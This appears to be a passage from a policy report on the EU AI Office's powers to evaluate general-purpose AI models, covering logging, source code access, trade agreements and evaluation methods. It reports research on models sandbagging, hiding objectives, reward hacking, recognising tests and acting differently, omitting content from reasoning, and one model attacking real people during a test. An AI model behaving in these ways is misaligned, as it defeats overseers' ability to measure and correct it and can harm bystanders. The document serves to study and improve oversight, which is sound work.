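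Uuk supports this power because a provider that can watch a test can adapt the model to it. If the provider saw in the logs that evaluators were asking about a particular pathogen, it could adjust its filter to block those questions before the test ended. The model would then pass, even though the filter still allowed similar questions about other pathogens. The provider might also learn from the logs which breach of the law the Commission suspected.

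Providers use logs as a basic security tool. CCIA Europe argues that switching them off conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattacks. It adds that data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators may also require logs. BSA objects that without logs, a provider cannot check that evaluators used its source code, weights or systems only for the stated purpose. It also says that Article 92 contains no basis for the power to have logs switched off.

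BSA's legal objection is weaker than the security objection. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set the conditions for evaluations, and keeping test questions secret from the company under test is a reasonable condition. On security, if a provider switched off its logs on the Commission's orders, an intruder with an evaluator's password could copy files without leaving a trace. The provider would have a good defence if the Commission later accused it of poor security, but that would not undo the theft of its weights.

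The Code of Practice asks providers to set up alerts for when someone copies the weights of an unreleased model to an unmanaged device, and to use tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices. An order to disable all logging would turn off these protections just as outsiders started using the system.

The Commission could avoid much of the conflict by having providers switch off only the logs of test questions and answers, which are mainly what a provider would need to adapt to a test. Providers could still log who connected, from where, and how much data left their systems, the main information they need to detect theft. Article 2(3) allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as necessary, so a broader order would be hard to justify in most cases. The separation is imperfect, because a record of which files evaluators opened could also reveal what they were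 looking for.

BSA suggested a compromise in which the provider and the Commission would agree on a logging protocol, but it did not describe how this would work. One possibility is a complete record that neither side can open alone, which they would unseal after the evaluation or if they suspected misuse. The provider could then check how evaluators had used their access. This would be too slow to stop a theft in progress, so the provider would still need live alerts for unusual data transfers. CCIA Europe proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments in which logging continues.

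The final regulation mentions neither proposal, but the Commission can set either as a condition of access. Combining live security alerts with a sealed record would protect both sides better than switching everything off.

### Models that run on someone else's computers

Many providers do not own the computers that run their models. They may rent them from a cloud company, or let several cloud companies offer the model to their own customers. BSA pointed out that these providers may have no legal right to give the Commission access to the infrastructure. It asked the Commission to limit such access to infrastructure the provider owns or controls, and to create a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies directly. The final text contains neither change.

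BSA has a good point. Article 92 obliges the provider or its representative to give access, and the fines in Article 101 apply to providers. A cloud company that only hosts someone else's model has no duty under either article to open its data centre. The Commission could fine the provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, which would be hard to show if the provider had asked its host for access and been refused.

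Still, the provider cannot simply cite its hosting contract. It must ensure that "technical or other constraints" do not materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission could argue that this covers contractual constraints. A cautious provider would therefore negotiate a right of access for regulators when it next renews the contract. Often, the Commission will need only the part of the system that the provider rents and controls, such as the serving code and filter settings.

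Once a provider has published a model's weights, thousands of organisations may run copies, and the provider may not host the model at all. BSA asked whose infrastructure the Commission would then be entitled to inspect. For most tests, the Commission would not need to inspect anyone's infrastructure, because it can download the weights and run the model on its own computers.

The Commission also has less reason to inspect how a provider protects weights that anyone can download. Under the Code of Practice, the duty to secure a model's weights ends when the provider publishes them, according to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's chapter on systemic risk.

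### What the Code of Practice offers external evaluators

Providers that have signed the Code's safety chapter promise external evaluators "adequate" access to their most advanced models. This can include access to gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if its weights or input changed slightly. Evaluators also get relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power to repeat their tests.

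| | The Commission, under Article 2 | External evaluators, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | Not named, but obtainable with the weights | Yes, where appropriate |
| Weights | Yes | Not required |
| Source code | Yes | Not named |
| Hosting infrastructure | Yes | Not named |
| Version with the fewest safety measures | Not named | Yes, where appropriate and if it exists |
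| Records of the test | The Commission may have logging disabled as far as necessary | The provider may not store or analyse inputs and outputs in a way that undermines the test, unless evaluators agree |

BSA argued that evaluators can do without weights, citing the Code, which lets providers offer access through an API, on site or on their own hardware. That passage, Measure 3.5, concerns monitoring after a model's release. For the fuller evaluations before release, the Code's appendix mentions activations and gradients, which an ordinary API does not supply. But a provider can calculate these for evaluators, so the Code does support BSA's view that outsiders can do demanding work while the provider keeps the weights.

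But the Code is a poor guide to the limits of the Commission's powers. The evaluators it covers help a provider assess its own model, and the provider largely decides what access is adequate, with security as one consideration. The Commission may be investigating a provider it suspects of breaking the law, and that provider has an interest in understating what evaluators need.

Signatories can also go without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Article 2 applies to providers whether or not they have signed the Code. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, while Meta declined.

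## Which findings need more than a model's outputs?

The access the Commission demands must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so evaluators first have to decide what they want to find out. They can answer some questions by prompting the model and reading its answers, but for others they need to read its reasoning, retrain it or examine its activations. For a few questions, there is no reliable method yet, even with full access.

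Casper, Kolt and colleagues made the case for deeper access in 2024. Charnock and colleagues cite them as finding that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its safety rules) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). Researchers have since measured how much deeper access adds. Based on their results, the table lists the least access that could plausibly answer each of five questions.

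| Question | Least access likely to answer it | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the released model refuse harmful requests? | The finished product, with its filters on and limits on use lifted | Attacks that nobody tried |
| What could it do without safeguards? | A helpful-only version with the filters off; retraining for a more cautious estimate | What better tools or more time would bring out |
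| Is it underperforming on purpose? | Its full written reasoning and the provider's own test results; retraining if the reasoning is unreliable | Underperformance that leaves no trace in the reasoning |
| Does it have a hidden aim? | Training data, and probably weights or activations | Whether a failed search means that there is no such aim |
| Does it behave differently when tested? | Logs of real use for comparison, or the ability to edit its reasoning or activations | Whether the result holds for other kinds of task |

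One kind of access does not always make up for the lack of another. For example, an evaluator who has the weights but no logs cannot compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose evaluators send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of it refusing all 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make this even less likely. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, after n tests without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

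A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow a million failures in a billion uses. The evaluators would need three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Grey-box access can help evaluators measure rare failures. They can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments, even if the model would give that answer only once in a million attempts. But this covers only the wordings they think to check, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

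The 0.1% limit also assumes that the 3,000 requests are a random sample of what the model will face in use. Evaluators who ask 30 questions 100 times each learn little about how the model responds to other questions. Attackers don't choose requests at random. They try variations until they find one that works, which they can then reuse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible prompts of 20 tokens (fragments of text) than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

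The calculation breaks down altogether if the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them than it would in real use.

### What the model could do without its safeguards

Outputs are good evidence of whether a released product refuses harmful requests. Testers can see from the output whether a jailbreak worked, and the time they need to find one is a useful measure of how strong the safeguards are. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used this measure in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

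Because safeguards can fail, evaluators also need to know what a model could do without them. They can learn much of this by querying a helpful-only version, with the filters off, through an API.

Their results may still be too low. When METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it cautioned that it had worked in a relatively short time and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. Whether evaluators conclude that a model "cannot" do something therefore depends partly on how hard they tried.

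Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, a technique called unlearning. Che and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to potentially harmful biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They saved copies at eight stages of each training run and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

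On a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, the original model got 70% right. After unlearning with the method that scored best overall, it got 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this to only 28%, so a black-box evaluator could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%, which shows that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

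Brief retraining, of at most 16 steps, undid every method that left the model generally useful. One method resisted retraining much better, but it made the model very poor at ordinary conversation. Evaluators therefore also need to test general competence, or they may mistake a loss of general ability for safety.

Retraining also gave a cautious upper estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. As a stricter check, team members from AISI tried the institute's confidential prompt attacks, which the rest of the team could not see. Retraining still did at least as well on 60 of the 65 versions, but the five exceptions show that it does not always reveal the worst case.

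All 65 versions came from one small model, so the figures may not carry over to the largest ones. If a model runs only on the provider's computers and no outsider can retrain it, its score after retraining probably overstates what a hacker could get from it today. A provider could fairly object to a decision based on that score alone. But the score shows how much could change if someone found a better jailbreak or stole the weights. Evaluators could meet the objection by reporting the scores from both before and after retraining.

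The objection does not apply to models with published weights, which outsiders can retrain. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks of this kind. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common toolkit for these attacks, which measures how harmful and how capable a model is after tampering. It reports that the most advanced open models are only several months behind the closed ones, so regulators will have little time before a dangerous ability in a closed model appears in one that anyone can retrain.

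Evaluators can run such a test without a copy of the weights if the provider retrains the model on the evaluators' data and lets them query the retrained model through an API.

### Is the model underperforming on purpose?

A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability but did not use it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's trends report, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

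A model that hides an ability, which is called sandbagging, can get the same score as one that lacks it, so evaluators need other evidence. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. IAPS also warns that developers now use models to help debug the systems that test them, which could let a misaligned model sabotage its own evaluation. That is a good reason for public evaluators to run their own test software.

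METR's 2025 evaluations show how much the reasoning can add. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reports that METR acknowledged its set-up for testing o3 would not detect certain kinds of adversarial behaviour, although it thought them unlikely. METR added that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

A few months later, METR had more information for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

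Neither the review nor the checklist requires access to weights, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers. The Commission would be in a stronger position because it can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading replies to a formal request.

However, written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how AI oversight is likely to change, based partly on interviews with 25 experts (AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces it). By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

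One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do this might also be able to choose a wrong answer without showing it in its written working.

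AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models it had told to leave the content out, so it did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

If evaluators can't rely on a model's reasoning, they can instead train the model briefly on correct answers and see whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain. The evidence for this method is indirect, because Che and colleagues studied knowledge that developers had suppressed, and a model that underperforms strategically may respond differently. There are also other methods, and in December 2025 the AI Security Institute published an exercise that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

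### Looking for a hidden aim

A model might also pursue an aim that it acquired in training and does not reveal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes the best-known experiment on this. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training, even when that meant exploiting the systems' errors and giving users worse answers. For example, the model learned that the systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

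Four teams that did not know the aim then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

This result is suggestive, but the experiment was small. Only one team was limited to the API, so its failure could be due to luck or skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The data may have mattered a great deal, because they included documents describing the scoring systems' errors, which a team could find by searching. This is relevant to public authorities because searching documents requires much less specialised skill than interpreting a model's activations.

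The teams also had good reason to expect there was something to find. An evaluator of a real model would not have that reason, and if a search found nothing, the evaluator could not tell whether the model had no hidden aim or had hidden it well.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators who look for deception also need activations, because safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad aim without removing it. The unlearning experiments lend this some support, since the training in those experiments also mostly hid what it was supposed to remove. But recognising an aim in a model's activations is much harder than using a quiz to test whether the model knows a fact. Apollo Research is also an external evaluator, so it has an interest in wider access.

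### When the model recognises the test

In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these findings as a problem for oversight, because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

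A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily act on it. In the worst case, though, it would always behave well when it suspected a test and would never suspect one in real use. Then 96% of the 3,000 clean tests in the earlier example would provide no evidence about real use. The other 120 would count only if the model had not recognised them as tests without saying so. With 120 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate would be 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high as the evaluators thought and would allow 25 million failures in a billion uses.

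A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI together edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. This experiment needed special access, because ordinary customers cannot edit a model's reasoning partway through a task. But a provider could offer that access through an API without handing over the weights.

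*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. For instance, a model that wrongly believes a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

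Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can't correct for this with a standard safety margin, so they need to measure it for each model. Hsu and Arnesen could do so because OpenAI has records of how its models behave in real use. Outsiders would need those records too, so usage logs are as important here as anything inside the model.

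Evaluators with ordinary API access can try a rougher version of the experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The method also measures only the effect of announcing a test, which would be small if the model had already guessed that it was being tested.

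A more ambitious approach is to make tests harder to recognise. The AI Security Institute built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, starting from a testing framework that Anthropic had published. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in the simulation than in the original framework. The institute checked the simulation's realism by running tasks based on its staff's use of Claude Code and comparing them with the real sessions. This work requires time and good records, but not access to a model's internals.

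Realistic tests have not solved the problem, though. In separate tests, the AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. It could not rule out that the models had detected the evaluation and behaved differently as a result.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people.

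They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could dismiss almost any alarming result by pointing to a line in the model's reasoning.

### Three dimensions and three levels of access

Because "access" can mean many things, Charnock and colleagues divide it into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. A shortage of one can make the others less useful. For example, evaluators who get a model's activations for only a week may not have time to build a test that uses them.

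The information covers training data, the set-up of the released product, the provider's own tests and its safety measures. Charnock and colleagues grade each from minimal to comprehensive. For the provider's tests, minimal information means assurances about the results. Substantial information adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive information includes full reports and transcripts.

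With about three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. More time lets them do both, but it costs more, and the provider may keep changing the model, so the tested version may differ too much from the one customers get.

Charnock and colleagues use these dimensions to derive three access levels, which they believe match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

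| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The levels would make it easier to compare evaluations, since "AL1" is much more specific than "independent testing". They suit official investigations less well. An investigator comparing tests with real use, for instance, may need comprehensive information but no access to the model's internals. An investigator who suspects that the model has a hidden aim may need to examine its internals even after a minor update.

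Choosing the access level by how capable the model seems is also somewhat circular, because a model that underperformed on purpose might look like a minor update and get the shallowest evaluation. Before settling for AL1, evaluators should at least read a sample of the model's reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access.

### How far can good information replace deep access?

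Methods for reading a model's internals are still immature. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview recognising tests in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time. Tools that examine activations found unspoken signs of recognition 6.5% of the time. In other work, a newer Anthropic method found such signs 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned a test. These figures are good evidence that written reasoning misses a lot, but they cannot show how much, because nobody has an independent count of how often the model recognised a test.

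Anthropic has since used its tools to look for an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. An AI model scores the transcripts, so the figure depends on that model's judgement as well as on the activations. The post also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would most want that estimate, and Anthropic has not provided it despite complete access to the model.

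In a more direct experiment on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test and saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. An evaluator with access only to outputs could not run this experiment. But suppressing those signals might also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour, so the increase doesn't prove that the models had been behaving better because they recognised a test.

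Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have any such tool that a company uses in its own tests. The request is reasonable, because outsiders can't check an internal experiment they can't repeat. The Commission could already ask for the tool, since its access may match that of the provider's employees.

Many official questions do not require access to a model's weights or source code. Evaluators can use outputs to find out whether a product refuses harmful requests, how long a jailbreak takes or whether a model can write a working cyberattack, as long as they have the right versions, enough time and the provider's own results. Such findings are also easier to defend than findings based on activations, which depend much more on an expert's interpretation. A provider that disputes a harmful answer can rerun the prompt, and a judge can read the transcript.

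METR's work on GPT-5 suggests that access to a model's reasoning and honest answers from its provider can help a great deal, even with a hard question like sandbagging. But METR warned that extending this approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable, and AISI's later results on silent problem-solving strengthen that warning.

If a few prompts bring out a dangerous ability, the Commission does not need the model's weights to prove that the ability exists. But if it wants to close a case because evaluators found no such ability, it should first have them retrain the model, or explain why retraining was unnecessary.

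## What would source code show that tests would not?

An auditor who reads the source code of an ordinary program, such as one that calculates tax, can work out what it will do, because programmers wrote every rule. Reading the code does not work for a language model, because its behaviour depends on its weights. A provider could replace the weights of a model that refuses dangerous requests with those of a model of the same design that answers them, without changing the serving code. Evaluators have to test a model to find out whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent.

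The source code shows what the provider built around the model. The training code shows how the provider selected data and which behaviour it rewarded, and the serving code shows which filters check a request. Other programs monitor use for signs of abuse, often without affecting the answer. A tester who asks for a bomb recipe can see the refusal, but not whether the request also alerted the provider's safety staff.

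BSA sees no added value in access to source code and fears leaks to competitors. It also objected, in an earlier position paper quoted by Newman (2024) in *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access*, that such access would require very deep technical knowledge of the system. Whether BSA is right about the value depends on what the Commission wants to find out.

### Computation and copyright

The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so it may want to check the figure when a provider reports slightly less. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 150 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while one with 170 billion weights trained on the same number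 of tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it.

Many models use only some of their weights for each token, so evaluators need to know how many. The files that accompany the training code contain this number, but a good technical description would too. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice already keep a Model Documentation Form, which specifies what information is meant for the AI Office, according to techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice*.

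The code also does not show how long the provider ran it. Records of chip use do. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. These records, or a cloud company's bills, are a better check on the provider's figure than the code, so BSA is largely right on this question.

The value of source code is less clear-cut for copyright. Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect training data from the web, to stay away, often in a file called robots.txt. The crawler's code shows whether it was written to follow that file, but not which sites it visited. Crawl logs list addresses and dates, which evaluators can compare with archived copies of the sites' instructions. The owners' server logs provide an independent check if the crawler used its real name. If the provider bought its data from someone else, its crawler's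 code is irrelevant.

Code can still help to explain why a violation happened. Fines require intent or negligence, so a provider that ignored thousands of opt-outs might blame a software error. A setting that made the crawler ignore opt-outs on news sites would be hard to explain as an error. The Commission should therefore start with the logs, and ask for the crawler's code if the logs are missing or the provider disputes the cause.

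### Filters and the model that customers get

BSA's claim is weakest on safety filters. If a provider declares that a filter checks every request for instructions on biological weapons, evaluators can send such requests and see whether it blocks them. But the serving code may skip the filter for large business customers, for some languages, or when the filter takes too long to respond. Someone testing in English from an ordinary account when traffic is low would miss all of these exceptions. An evaluator who reads the code can find them and then test each one.

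Logs that recorded the filter's decision on every request would be almost as useful as the code, because a missing decision would reveal a gap. However, logs show only gaps that have already occurred, while the code can also show what would happen during a surge in traffic. Providers often control features through settings stored outside the code, so a filter can be present in the code but switched off in production. To check that the filter runs as declared, evaluators therefore need the code, the current settings and a sample of the logs.

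Evaluators also need to know that they tested the model customers use. They can calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the provider's live servers. They don't need source code to do this. If the provider compresses the model to run it more cheaply, the fingerprints will differ, and evaluators should test the compressed version.

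Source code is useful when a provider runs several models and a program decides which one answers. That program might send easy questions to a cheaper model or, in the worst case, send the evaluators' questions to a safer one. Evaluators could also find this in deployment logs, but only if the provider keeps them honestly.

The harm a leak would do also depends on which code leaks. Training code may contain methods that took years to develop and that a competitor could copy, but evaluators rarely need it for the four questions above. Leaked filter code would mainly help people evade the filter, which is a real danger but different from the commercial harm BSA describes. The part of a crawler that handles opt-outs has little commercial value. BSA's concern is a good reason to request only the relevant parts of the code, but not to rule out access altogether.

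### What code review found at Huawei

Britain has tried code review on a large scale, though for telephone networks rather than AI. In November 2010, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired its oversight board. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

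The centre completed evaluations of 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators. One of its studies compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. The newer version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006. An attack from outside might have revealed one of these flaws, but the code also showed that more were likely because Huawei was not keeping track of what its products contained.

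Reviewers also looked for functions that copy data in memory without proper checks, which attackers can exploit. In the finished program on one circuit board, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions, although Huawei's own rules prohibited them. Only the source code could show that developers had made a function with "safe" in its name call an unsafe one, which made the code appear to follow the rules. The oversight board concluded that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

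The same thing could happen at an AI company. A function named "block dangerous request" might no longer block anything, and an evaluator who read only the provider's documents or skimmed the code would not notice.

The review also helped the NCSC judge the cause of the defects, which it attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

### What the centre could not assure

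For years, the centre could not prove that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Engineers turn source code into a finished program, called a binary, in a process called a build. If reviewers can repeat the build and get a binary equivalent to the one in use, they know they have read the right code.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had sent it only part of the code. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code from 2017. By early 2019, the centre had succeeded with one product, but no British operator could install that version. Huawei's build process was disorderly and some of its tools were unpredictable, so the same code could produce different results. In 2019, the centre verified eight builds. That year it also had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, because the four British operators did not all use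 the same one.

Even a match showed only that reviewers had the right code, not that the code was secure. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the quality of its software did not improve overall. The board gave "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

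In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new American sanctions would make the equipment harder to assess. The government later ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to *Huawei legal notices issued*. Britain had learned a great deal about the risks from code review, but the review could not make Huawei's products safe.

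Part of the centre's problem would be easier to solve for an AI model. Weights do not have to be compiled, so evaluators can use a fingerprint to match the file they tested to the one in use. The serving code and filters would still need the kind of check that took the centre years.

Training code is harder to verify. To prove that it produced a particular set of weights, evaluators would have to repeat the training, at roughly the original cost. They could instead repeat a short stretch between two checkpoints and see whether the result is close to the second checkpoint, but they would learn little about the rest of the training.

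BSA's point about expertise also has some merit. About 40 specialists worked on a single company's products for a decade, and they used software tools to scan code that was too long to read. An AI Office evaluation will probably have fewer people and much less time. Its evaluators are more likely to succeed if they ask a narrow question, such as when the serving code skips a filter, than if they try to review everything.

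### A last resort for high-risk systems

The AI Act restricts access to source code more tightly in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, gives the national authorities that supervise these systems full access to documentation and training data, as far as their tasks require it. Under Article 74(13), they can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They must also have exhausted the tests and audits they can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

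Article 92(3), which covers general-purpose models, mentions source code without either condition. The most natural reading is that the legislature chose not to make it a last resort there, since it had written such a rule elsewhere in the same Act. The nearest equivalent in Article 92 is that compliance evaluations are allowed only when the provider's information is insufficient.

A provider could reply that proportionality leads to much the same result as Article 74(13). Article 78(2) limits authorities to data they strictly need, and Article 2(4) of the European Commission's implementing regulation refers to access to the elements "necessary" for the evaluation's objectives. These rules protect the provider, but less than Article 74(13) would, because they do not require the Commission to try other checks first.

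Trade policy accounts for some of the caution in Article 74. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes a Euractiv report on an internal Commission note of 9 April 2021. In the note, the trade department asked colleagues drafting the AI Act to remove references to "full" access to source code for authorities and private auditors, and to include a duty of confidentiality. Euractiv reported that these changes were meant to align the Act with the EU's trade agreement with Britain, and that all of them appeared in the Commission's proposal later that month.

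Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the rules for general-purpose models much later, in December 2023, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). This may be why Article 92 lacks similar wording, but the timing alone does not prove it.

A non-governmental organisation requested trade department papers on the Act in April 2023. The Commission withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, arguing that publication could harm its position in trade talks. It granted wider access in September 2024, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*.

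Authorities may not use Article 74(13) much for some time. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for a large group of high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Until those duties apply, a national authority will struggle to show that it needs source code to check whether a provider has met them. The Commission could well demand source code under Article 92 before any national authority does so under Article 74(13).

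### Trade agreements that protect source code

Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from the other side's companies. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments introduced these clauses because some countries had made foreign companies hand over their technology in return for permission to do business. Many of the clauses apply only when a government makes disclosure a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement has no such limit. It bars either side from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company from the other, with some listed exceptions.

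If the Commission wanted to see a British provider's code, the agreement's exceptions would matter a great deal. One covers regulators that enforce laws on "public safety with regard to users online", provided they protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. This fits an inspection of a chatbot's safety filters well, but it fits less well when the danger is that a user might build a weapon and harm people who have never used the chatbot. The general and security exceptions might cover that case.

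Another exception, for protecting and enforcing intellectual property rights, could cover the crawler's code in a copyright case. No exception clearly covers checking how much computation a provider used, but the Commission can do that with records.

The EU's agreement with Japan contains a similar ban. It has exceptions for competition law and intellectual property, but none specifically for online safety, so the Commission would have to rely on the general exceptions, such as the one for protecting human life or health.

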